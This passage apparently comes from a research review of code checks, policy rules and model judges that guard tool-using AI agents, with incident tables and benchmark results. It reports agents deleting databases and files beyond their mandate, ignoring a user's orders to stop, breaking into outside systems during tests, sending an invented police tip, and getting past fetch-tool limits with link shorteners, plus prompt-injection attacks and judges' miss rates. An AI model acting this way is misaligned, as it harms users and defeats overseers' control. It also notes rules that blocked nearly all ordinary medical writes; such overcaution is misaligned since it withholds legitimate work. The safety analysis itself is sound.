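Even in banking, the checks missed some harmful payments. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed a planted instruction but sent the money to someone already in the account's history, usually a friend of the user. The rule allowed payments to these recipients, and only the reason for the payment was wrong.

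### Medical rules that blocked nearly every write

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automated the translation of Hong and colleagues' medical policy into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what.

A program builds a schema from the tool descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro then reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules. Cedar's software checks the rules for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, contradictions and rules that can have no effect, and sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the meaning of the policy and also sends back comments. This repeats until the rules pass both checks. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy format requirements from the earlier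 study's tool code, because the policy text doesn't contain them.

Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A second program therefore reads the earlier messages and calls and gives Cedar the facts it needs, such as whether the user has confirmed a pending request to change a medical record.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. The table covers only runs in which the agent attempted a write.

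| Tasks | Set-up in the recorded run | Runs with a write | Runs blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original tools | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Separate tool for each type of request | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools and the earlier checks | 86 | 85 |
| Manipulative user | Original tools | 34 | 34 |
| Manipulative user | Separate tools | 33 | 33 |
| Manipulative user | Separate tools and the earlier checks | 32 | 32 |

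The researchers present this as wider coverage of the policy, since the earlier study wrote code for only 23 of the 88 statements. The coverage is clearly wider for writes, but a single rule that refused every write would have done at least as well on this table. The Cedar rules stopped ordinary work as often as they stopped attacks, even though the ordinary tasks weren't designed to tempt the agent into breaking a rule.

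Many of the blocked actions probably did violate the policy as written. The policy requires the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before a write, and the rules for these two requirements fired most often, 416 times each. If an agent ordered medication without asking, the refusal was correct under the policy, even if the patient and the medication were right.

Other blocks look stricter than the policy. For example, the restatement rule, as described, allows an agent to give a patient's name and date of birth, but according to comments in the code, the program that supplies the facts looks for the date of birth and medical record number. An agent that gave only the name and date of birth would satisfy the policy but fail the check. A rule about the priority of service requests, which fired 280 times, came from the earlier study's tool code, not the policy.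 Since no medical expert reviewed the policy, even a correctly enforced rule may forbid something a hospital would want.

Mondl and colleagues measured coverage rather than completed tasks, and their replay can't show how much work the rules would have prevented. As in Sigdel and Baral's simulation, the calls were already fixed, so the agent couldn't respond to a refusal. A live agent might have restated the patient's details, asked for confirmation and then retried the write.

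### Why the hand-written checks cost nothing

Hong and colleagues tested live agents on the same medical tasks and found that checks didn't reduce task success. With 23 of the policy's requirements checked in code, GPT-5 solved 67% of the tasks, compared with 59% when it had the same tools without checks. The agent couldn't have achieved this gain by doing nothing, because none of the tasks was designed to test whether it would refuse.

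Their explanation, based on the transcripts, is that a refusal keeps the agent from finishing with a wrong result. The agent learns from the error message which requirement it broke and why, and can then correct the call or choose a permitted alternative. PolicyGuard's advantage over ToolGuard supports this, since agents recovered more often when the refusal included instructions on what to do next.

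The researchers also wrote the checks by hand and tested each one against the benchmark's data, which should remove faults like the inverted payment rule, but a deployed system would receive requests that nobody had tested. Their measure of success was also more forgiving than the one Kang and colleagues used, because an agent had to solve each task only once, not four times in a row. With only 50 airline tasks, a moderate drop in success could have gone unnoticed.

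## Which recorded incidents a check would have stopped

Three collections published in late 2026 cover agent failures outside researcher-designed tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public reports of incidents and security flaws. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sorts incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people it affected. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) logs the mistakes that coding agents made in one person's files.

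| Collection | Where the cases come from | What it leaves out | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17 kinds of public source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, 2022 to September 2026 | Events without a quotable source, text-only jailbreaks, studies of biased output | 487 |
| Wang and colleagues | Two public incident databases, as of June 2026 | Cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm, disputes over training data | 695 |
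| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | Change logs, audits and a diary, September and October 2026 | Small mistakes corrected in chat | 118 |

None of the collections counts the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show which kinds of failure people notice and write down.

### Attacks, accidents and demonstrations

Most of the registry's 487 records describe no harm. Of these, 285 describe flaws that someone reported or demonstrated, and only 5 of those flaws hurt a real party. Kumar and colleagues therefore concentrate on the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Real harm occurred in 81 of these (24%). The next table totals the categories in their breakdown of the 336.

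| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| A failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Of the harmful records, 42% involved no attacker. The full registry lists 92 failures without an attacker, but only 38 of them are included here. In 44 of the others, the system that acted was not generative, and in the remaining ten, the system didn't act itself.

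Flow checks, which trace where the values in a call came from, mainly guard against attacks and do little to stop an agent that deletes the wrong files on its own. Tests built only around attackers miss the same failures. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used security benchmark, contain an instruction planted by an attacker.

The 24% of records with real harm is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to use an agent, because it depends on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with real harm. Leaving out that site raises the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

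The registry can't show how well checks work either. Its sources don't report how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the tools the agent could use are unknown in all of them. Records where the agent needed approval for consequential actions can't be compared directly with those where it was fully autonomous, because 23 of the 25 records with approval are reported flaws or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Harm occurred in 2 of those 25 records and in 32 of the 59 with full autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for this difference in record type, the shares involving harm were 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy.

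### Harmful words and harmful actions

Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 database records by product name, tag and words in the title. They read 950 candidates and kept 695. To test the search, they read 280 of the records it had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total.

The incidents are sorted into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can involve several. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person took part in each step. Many of these harms consist of text, such as newspaper articles that ChatGPT invented under the names of real reporters, so a check on tool calls would not catch them. The agent took the lead in the other 242 incidents, which are closer to the cases such checks are meant for.

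| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | The 242 in which the agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did more than the user had asked | 38% | 38% |
| People couldn't tell where information came from | 32% | 17% |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had effects | 22% | 16% |
| The user couldn't easily pause or limit the agent | 12% | 15% |
| There was no time to stop a visible failure | 9% | 22% |
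| The agent used old permissions for new purposes | 6% | 12% |

These categories don't correspond directly to kinds of check. In the most common category, for example, one agent bought groceries when its user had only asked about prices. A confirmation button could prevent that. In the same category, a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work. A rule could limit where that agent may post, but on a site where the agent is allowed to write, it couldn't block spiteful posts without also blocking fair ones.

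Failures with no time to intervene rose from 9% to 22%. This favours automatic checks, because a program that runs before each call can act in time when a person watching the agent can be too slow.

### Everyday mistakes in one repository

Public databases rarely include small mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded them in a private repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and official deadlines. Three agent tools edited the repository every day, and the developer's policy was to log every failure that could recur.

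| Failure | Number | Came back after the fix | Did not come back | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 (41%) | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 (17%) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Runtime or provider failure | 14 (12%) | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Synchronisation | 6 (5%) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Destructive or risky action | 6 (5%) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rule violation | 4 (3%) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Secret or privacy risk | 4 (3%) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
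| Other, including bad output and crashes | 16 (14%) | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Destructive actions and leaks, the subject of most headlines about agents, make up 10 of the 118 failures. The largest group is stale documentation. For instance, an agent adds a script but doesn't update a sentence elsewhere that gives the number of scripts. The harm usually comes from omission, because the agent's edit is correct but a second edit is missing.

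The 41% share for stale documentation depends heavily on one day. Two audits of the whole repository on 14 October found 35 of the 48 cases. Without that day, the share falls to 13 of 83 failures, or 16%.

Many stale statements do conflict with a second record. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a language model audit on 47 of them, 42 of which contradicted another current file. A fixed program can compare a written count with the number of files in a folder, but it can't check a paragraph that describes what a script used to do. In an average run of the audit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found only half of the 47 real stale statements, compared with 80% of 20 planted errors, so planted errors were again easier to find.

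### What happened after someone added a check

The same ledger gives rare data on whether failures return. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Wrong counts of skills (instruction files for particular tasks) and scripts turned up next, and checks for those followed on 3 October. References to scripts that no longer existed turned up after that and were fixed on 9 October. Five days later, the audits found 38 more stale statements, logged as 35 cases. Each check stopped the pattern it was written for, but a different form of the same problem appeared within one to nine days.

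Overall, 39 failures came back in some form and 8 did not, but these counts can't be read as the failure rate of the fixes. A failure counted as gone only after at least seven days without a repeat, and 53 of the 118 were too recent to judge. A repeat only had to be of the same kind, so a new stale sentence counted even if the one that was fixed stayed correct. The figures also combine 38 fixes in code, 23 written rules for the agent, and 57 simple corrections of the faulty document.

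Replays of old failures test individual checks more directly. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi copied the repository as it stood before a fix, gave the agent the original task, and repeated this with the fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left a wrong number behind in all three runs without the check on skill counts, and in neither of the two runs it completed with the check. With the check in place, the program refused to save the change and listed the faulty lines, and the agent corrected them. So few runs are slim evidence, but the result agrees with the live tests in which agents recovered after an informative refusal.

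Three of the other old failures didn't occur on this model, with or without their fixes. In one, a destructive command had wiped unsaved notes. This time the agent saved the notes first, so the check against that command was never triggered. Better models may make some checks unnecessary, though three runs are too few to show that a failure is gone.

The program that guards against destructive commands also had faults. It searches the text of each command for forbidden patterns. It once blocked a harmless edit because the accompanying message quoted a forbidden command, and it made the same mistake again weeks later. It also missed a forbidden command if the agent put an extra option in the middle. In 74 recorded sessions, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite shared history. The ledger doesn't record how many of these calls would have done damage.

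### Ten incidents and the checks they called for

None of the collections records which check would have stopped an incident, so the classification in the next table is this report's own judgement. Six of the ten incidents come from press reports that Wang and colleagues summarise. Official or company documents describe the other four: Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

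The second column gives the check that needs the least information, with checks ranked from least to most as argument, state, history, and flow. A total ban on a tool would stop almost anything, so a rule counts only if the agent could still do most of its intended work. A rule counts as foreseeable if someone had already stated it, or if programmers routinely apply it to software with the same powers. An asterisk marks a borderline case.

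| What the agent did | Least informative check | Foreseeable? | Legitimate work it would also block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a freeze on changes (2025)* | State: no changes to production while a freeze is on | Yes, the user had ordered the freeze | Urgent repairs during a freeze |
| A Cursor agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, and its backups, with an access token issued for managing domains | Argument: this token may only make domain calls | Yes | Storage work that relied on the same token |
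| Google's Antigravity, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted a whole drive partition | Argument: no deletions outside the project folder | Yes | Clearing caches that several projects share |
| Amazon's Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system, which took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours (2025) | History: a second person has approved the change | Yes, Amazon normally required this | Urgent fixes when nobody can approve them |
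| Meta's support assistant sent password reset links to attackers (2026) | State: the email address matches the one on the account | Yes, Meta meant to check this | Recovery by owners who have lost their old email address |
| Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests | Argument: no network address outside the test | Yes, the tests were meant to run offline | None |
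| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police (2026)* | Argument: no form submissions on outside websites | Partly, Anthropic had banned similar actions | Searches, sign-ups and other harmless forms |
| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | History: the user has confirmed the purchase | Yes | Purchases the user has already ordered, until a second confirmation |
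| Claude Cowork, asked to clean up a desktop, removed a folder with some 15 years of family photos* | History: the user has confirmed the list of files | Partly | Any clean-up while the user is away |
| Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount after flying (2022)* | None, because there was no tool call | The correct rule was on the airline's website | Not applicable |

A check would fairly clearly have refused the harmful call in six of the ten incidents, or nine counting the borderline cases of Replit, the police tip and the family photos. Four of the nine need only an argument check, which is more than the airline tests would suggest. This is probably because several of these agents could run commands or reach any website, so limiting paths or addresses removes a lot of power at once. An airline agent with 14 narrow tools doesn't have that power.

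No incident in the table needs a flow check, but that reflects the choice of incidents. The 44 harmful attacks in the registry probably include many that only a flow check could stop.

### The difficult cases

Whether a state check would have stopped the Replit deletion depends on where the freeze was recorded. Wang and colleagues argue that a ban typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A program can't read the ban there. The state check works if the freeze is a switch in the software that the user turns on and the agent can't turn off. An argument check could instead refuse every command that deletes a database, but this would also block routine deletions of test databases, and the command doesn't always show whether a database is a test one.

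404 Media reported that hackers asked Meta's support assistant to change the email address on an account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Early coverage described the chatbot as easily fooled. In a notice quoted by Gizmodo, Meta wrote that the support tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the requester's email address with the one on the account. If Meta's explanation is right, the missing safeguard was a one-line state check, and a language model more likely to refuse suspicious requests would have been a poor substitute for it.

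Meta counted 20,225 people affected between 17 April and 31 May, though SecurityWeek notes that some of those accounts may have been opened by their real owners. A strict comparison would block some real owners along with the attackers, because people use the tool when they can't get into their accounts, and some have also lost the old email address. 404 Media also spoke to users who found no way to reach a human after losing an account, and a false block would be permanent for them.

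Whether a check would have stopped the police tip depends on how broad its rule is. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on random webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model then wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

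No structural check can distinguish a false tip from a true one, so a check would have to refuse every form submission. That would also stop many harmless example tasks, since a website's search box is a form too. If the agent clicks at a position on the screen, the call alone may not show whether the click submits a form, so the program also has to read the page. Anthropic chose a broader remedy and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

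Of the incidents in the table, the deletion of the family photos comes closest to a semantic failure. The user had asked for a clean-up, the folder was in the place to be cleaned, and the deletion was a valid command. It was harmful because the photos were valuable to their owner. A confirmation that listed the folders by name would probably have helped, but only if the user read it.

Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and got past the usual approval by two people. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that approval steps fail like other safeguards. It is also evidence that the history check has to treat the agent as a separate party, so that its changes need approval from someone other than the person whose access it uses.

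Air Canada's chatbot wrote that a customer could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Under the policy on the page it linked to, customers could not apply after travelling. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Fixed wording for refund rules, which would be a check on messages, could have prevented the error. But the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and in 2022 the sentence may well have been a stored reply, in which case the wording was already fixed and wrong.

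### Hindsight

Anyone who classifies an incident already knows which call did the damage. Abedjan and colleagues had the same advantage of hindsight with missed data errors. A rule against using police tip forms is obvious after October 2026, but nobody would have singled out using those forms beforehand from the thousands of other things a browsing agent might do.

This objection applies less to the Replit, Kiro, Instagram and security-test cases, because someone had stated or intended the rule before the incident. The user had ordered the freeze, Amazon normally required two people to approve such changes, Meta meant to compare the addresses, and Anthropic's tests were supposed to run without internet access. These rules weren't enforced, which supports the finding from written policies that many rules could become checks but haven't.

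For the other incidents, a fair test would count the false blocks from all the rules a cautious team might have written, not just from the one that turned out to matter. The table counts only each rule's own false blocks. Rules can accumulate quickly. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the instructions for agents grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in six weeks, even though the developer cut them by a third along the way.

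Refusing a call doesn't always prevent the harm, either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the actions Anthropic disclosed were forms of "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one group of cases, Claude used link shorteners to get past the limits on its webpage-fetching tool. Those limits were structural checks, and Claude found calls that passed them. "Would have stopped" in the table therefore means only that the check would have refused the recorded call.

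A few checks would only have reduced the damage. In one incident not listed in the table, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Meta employee's emails and ignored her orders to stop. By the time she reached her computer, more than 200 were gone. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of them but not the first 20, and it would have slowed every large clean-up she wanted.

### Which failures become public

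Public incidents probably overstate the share of harmful agent behavior that structural checks can catch. The failures that people notice are often large and sudden and break an obvious rule, while failures in which every call and value is valid tend to stay hidden. A deleted database gets noticed within minutes. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police website on 18 July and sat among messages marked as spam. Fortune reports that the police learned of it in October, when Anthropic told them. A voucher that an airline agent issues without reason may never be noticed, since it looks like any other voucher.

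Another bias works in the opposite direction because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, safeguards that hold are seldom reported. When a lookup rejects a reservation id that doesn't exist, there is no incident to record. The collections therefore leave out the harmful calls that existing checks refuse, which were the easiest to catch.

Even a company with complete records can overlook serious cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three break-ins. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts, from tests with internet access, that the first search had missed. The company went on to scan about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe. Most companies that use agents don't publish comparable reviews.

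The number of small failures recorded depends even more on how hard people look. For example, a single day of audits found 35 cases of stale documentation. Language also affects which incidents were found, because Kumar and colleagues searched in English.

These biases help explain why between six and nine of ten well-known incidents broke a rule that a program could test, compared with only 12% to 44% of the wrong runs in the airline tests. Those tests also counted mistakes that nobody would have reported.

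## Bringing more failures within reach of a check

The agent's tools partly determine how many harmful actions a fixed program can catch. An airline could give its agent one tool that runs any database command, or separate tools for cancelling, rebooking and issuing vouchers. A check can read much more from a call to a separate tool, because the call names the action and puts each fact in its own field.

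### Typed tools instead of web requests

In the original MedAgentBench, the medical assistant has two general tools, one for fetching data from a web address and one for sending data to it. The assistant writes the address and contents of every request itself. Hong and colleagues replaced these tools with eight typed ones, one for each type of request the records system accepts, with named fields for the details. They ran GPT-5 with each set and didn't enforce any checks, so the two sets can be compared directly.

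| Result | Two general tools | Eight typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, 300 ordinary tasks | 39% | 23% |
| Unclassified runs, same tasks | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe runs, 50 tasks with a manipulative user | 78% | 62% |
| Ordinary tasks solved | 64% | 59% |

Some of the unclassified runs were probably unsafe too, so the gap on ordinary tasks may be larger than 16 points. But a run also counted as unsafe if the model couldn't supply a field that a check needed, so part of the drop may reflect missing information rather than wrong actions. With the typed tools, the model solved about 15 fewer tasks, and the researchers don't report whether that difference is significant.

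They don't explain the drop in unsafe runs either, but the form of the calls suggests a reason. In this invented example, an agent orders the same medication with each kind of tool:

```
General tool:
    POST(address = ".../medication-orders",
         body = "{patient: P204, order: 'metformin 500 mg twice daily'}")

Typed tool:
    order_medication(patient_id = "P204", drug = "metformin",
                     dose = 500, unit = "mg", times_per_day = 2)
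```

With the typed tool, the agent can't send the order to the wrong address or leave out the unit, and the list of fields shows it what to find out first. The agent doesn't seem to have become safer by doing less, since in the recordings that Mondl and colleagues replayed, it tried to change records in almost as many ordinary runs with the typed tools as with the general ones.

Typed tools also make checks easier to write. With one, a rule about doses only has to compare a few fields with a table. With the general tool, the program has to recognise that the request orders medication and find the dose in a line of text. It also has to cover every other address that accepts such an order, much as Schneider's rule against sending messages has to cover every way of sending one.

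With typed tools, nobody has to work out what a request does. But the model still chooses the patient and drug, and an order for the wrong patient has the same fields as an order for the right one.

### Adding the missing fact to the call

A typed call may still lack a fact that the check needs. For example, the airline's cancellation call lacked the customer's id until Hong and colleagues added it. The id removes the need for the model's judgement only if the login system fills it in, because the password has already identified the customer. If the model fills it in, the check still depends on the model getting the id right.

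An added field can also repeat a fact in a different form. Suppose the cancellation tool required the destination as well as the reservation id. In the Denver case, the agent would send JK9O19 with "Denver", and the program would refuse because JK9O19 goes to Los Angeles. This check works only if the agent takes the destination from the conversation. If it copies the destination from the reservation, or has misunderstood which trip Mia Li means, the two fields will agree and the program will accept the call.

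Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar mistake by the company's coding agent. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A field for the job's owner would let a program stop the agent from deleting other people's jobs, but it wouldn't help if the user had two jobs with similar names.

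### Making a vague rule precise

A company can also reword a vague rule so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the ban on offering compensation before the customer asks with a narrower rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The next table uses invented messages to compare this rule with a looser one that accepts any message containing the word.

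| Customer's message | Did the customer ask? | Exact match | Contains the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| "I'd like compensation for the delay" | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| "Can I get some money back for this?" | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| "I don't want compensation, just another flight" | No | Refuse | Allow |

The exact match stops the agent from volunteering a voucher, but it also blocks vouchers for most customers who ask in their own words. The looser rule allows vouchers for some of those customers, but also for a customer who asked for nothing.

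Either way, the customer now has to make the judgement, and she has to know the right word. The agent could tell her to type it, but then it would be offering compensation, which the original rule forbids. A "Request compensation" button that every customer can see would also amount to an offer.

A precise rule can also require more than the original. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents so that the customer's details are collected before the trip details. The second agent starts only when the first has the customer's details. This guarantees the order, but the company has to rebuild the system, and a customer who opens with "I need to get to Boston on Friday" may have to repeat it.

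Once code enforces a rule, the company can delete that rule from the prompt. The researchers expect a shorter prompt to help the model follow the remaining rules, though the agent would then learn about a deleted rule only when the code refused an action. They didn't test this, since their agents always had the full policy.

### Domain knowledge in machine-readable form

Some checks need expert knowledge, like the ten medical rules that Hong and colleagues left out of their code. In some fields, experts have already recorded such knowledge in an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the field, how they relate and which values they can take. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) converted chemistry ontologies into tools.

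GPT-5 read an ontology and wrote Python functions for creating and linking records. GPT-4o then entered facts from scientific papers into a database, which it could change only through these functions. The functions reject any entry that breaks the ontology's formal rules and return an explanation.

In one example, a paper describes a mixture "heated at 120 C for 12 h". The agent first entered the unit as "C". The tool rejected this and listed the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The agent then tried again with "degree Celsius".

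The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about making metal-organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. Measured against 6,705 human-annotated items, the system had 84% precision and 81% recall. When the researchers switched off the checks and their error messages, the F1 score for synthesis steps fell from 0.84 to 0.57, mainly because more records were incomplete or had faulty step numbers. Scores for the other three types of information barely changed.

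Even with the checks on, 857 of the 5,082 step details the system recorded, or 17%, didn't match the annotations. Some of these may differ only in wording, because the comparison required an exact match. But the rules would also accept a valid value that is wrong for the paper, such as 210 degrees Celsius instead of 120.

The experts who wrote the ontology decided in advance which units and relations are valid, so the model no longer has to. The model still makes other decisions, such as what counts as a separate step. The ontology addresses these in plain English comments, which the system passes on as instructions but doesn't enforce. Generating the tools cost $5.70 in model fees, not counting the experts' work on the ontologies.

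### Evidence from a separate program

An agent can also act on a false belief about what is on its screen. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, built a gate for agents that work with screenshots, documents and web pages. Each type of action has a list of facts that must hold. Separate programs check these facts by reading the page's code, its visible text and the description it provides for screen readers. They never use what the agent writes as evidence, and they issue a certificate for each fact they confirm. The gate is a fixed program that allows an action only if every fact on the list has a valid certificate.

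| Action | Facts that need a certificate |
|---|---|
| Click | The button exists at that position, it matches the task, and its source is safe |
| Send an email | The recipient is trusted, the text reflects what the user wants, and the attachment is allowed |

In one group of tests, the user names a plausible but untrusted website, for example by asking to pay a bill at edison-billing.com. Without certificates, a model-based judge allowed four of six such actions because the user had asked for them. The gate refused all six because it checks domains against a list of trusted ones. Whoever maintains the list must now judge which websites to trust, and the gate would also refuse a real electricity company that is missing from it.

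Zhang and colleagues built 200 tasks to test the complete system. The gate allowed all 60 harmless tasks and none of the 140 unsafe actions. In a second test with a real browser, it allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions, asked the user to confirm the other five, and allowed none of 85 unsafe ones. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the tasks themselves. They also replayed 7,488 tasks from existing benchmarks without any unsafe actions, but that test assumed the certificates were correct, so it only shows that the gate follows its own rules.

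They give an upper bound on the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action through the gate:

$$\Pr[\text{wrongly allowed}] \le \delta_{\text{schema}} + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \sum_{p}\epsilon_p$$

The first term is the probability that the list omits a fact that matters, and the second is the probability that a fault in the software lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported fact *p* on the list, *ε* is the probability that a program certifies it anyway. If the first two terms are 2% and 0.5%, and the action depends on two unsupported facts with an *ε* of 1% each, the bound is 4.5%.

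These terms can be large. In the tests, 40% of the attacks based on a false belief got through when the gate relied on only one source of evidence. An attacker who could rename or remove the fields that describe a page's contents succeeded in 428 of 600 attempts.

The lists of facts are another weak point. GPT-5.4's lists for 12 new tools exactly matched only 46% of the 50 facts that experts considered necessary, or 88% under a looser comparison that grouped similar facts. Repairs after simulated attacks raised this to 96%, and an expert's review raised it to 100%. The 100% is weak evidence that the lists were complete, since experts also defined what a complete list was.

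Two of the required facts, that a button matches the task and that an email reflects what the user wants, are semantic. The six kinds of certificate mostly describe what is on the page. The one that comes closest to establishing either fact shows that a piece of text came from the user, but not that the agent understood it. Both facts still require a semantic judgement, which the program that issues the certificate now has to make.

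### How well models judge the remaining cases

Companies can leave such judgements to a second language model. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this worked with the models of the time. The researchers gave agents 356 tasks with real tools, including a browser, a command line and a company chat. Two experts labelled 100 runs by GPT-4o, agreeing with each other on 94%, and the researchers compared these labels with GPT-4.1's.

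| Label | Experts | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| Safe | 7.6% | 21.7% |
| Failed before reaching anything dangerous | 20.7% | 42.4% |

Even if all of GPT-4.1's flags were correct, it found only about half of the unsafe runs. It often missed harm that the agent didn't put into words, such as when the agent never agreed to an unsafe request but called the tools to carry it out. It also took errors such as a failed login to mean the whole task had failed, even when the agent recovered and went on to the dangerous part.

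The researchers also wrote a fixed script for each task to check for damage such as a deleted file or leaked document. Among GPT-4o runs that reached a dangerous point, the judge flagged 66% and the scripts 33%. The scripts flagged fewer because they don't count failed attempts. But in 6% of GPT-4o's tasks and 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's, the judge rated a run safe even though the script had found damage. Many of these cases involved passwords or other security details.

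Later studies suggest that a model's accuracy depends on the question it is given. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared labels from three newer models with human labels on 200 runs by coding agents. The models' labels matched the human ones well on which files an agent had read and whether it had damaged its environment. They matched less well on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a judge agreed with an expert on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs by phone agents.

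Judges can also flag safe answers as unsafe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find unsafe answers by agents that remember earlier conversations. Depending on the label, recall was 95% to 100%, but precision was only 50% to 69%. An overall agreement rate can hide this difference, and *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) criticises earlier studies of tool-calling agents for reporting only that figure, from a small sample.

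### A judge that reads calls before they run

Anthropic published a more direct measurement for Claude Code, in which a judge can block an action before it happens. Fixed rules first allow calls to tools that only read data and edits inside the project folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the remaining calls in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the call and makes the final decision.

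| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The complete system thus catches 83% of real overreach, with a false-block rate of 0.4%. The sample had only 52 cases of real overreach, of which the system missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which somebody noticed the problem. Synthetic errors were again easier to catch than real ones.

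At these rates, about 68% of the blocks would be correct if one call in 100 were harmful, but only about 17% if one in 1,000 were. But a wrong block does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the judge took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Deciding whether Mia Li's yes covers the trip the agent is about to cancel poses the same difficulty.

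The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor text planted on a web page could mislead the judge. A version that read only the calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, as Kang and colleagues' judge did when it wasn't shown the conversation. A structural check could fill a gap in the chosen design. If the agent deletes job "abc123", the judge can't check whether that id came from a search or the agent made it up, but a fixed program can look it up in the log.

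### When the judge has to draw a fine line

The same system did much worse in a harder stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test's 128 scenarios covered tasks such as deleting old code branches and cancelling jobs, and deliberately put targets the user had authorised next to similar ones the user hadn't. The system missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). The article notes that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions rather than borderline cases.

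The judge caused only some of these misses. The published rates imply that 51 of the unauthorised actions never reached it, presumably because the fixed rules had already let them through. The judge missed 70% of those it did read.

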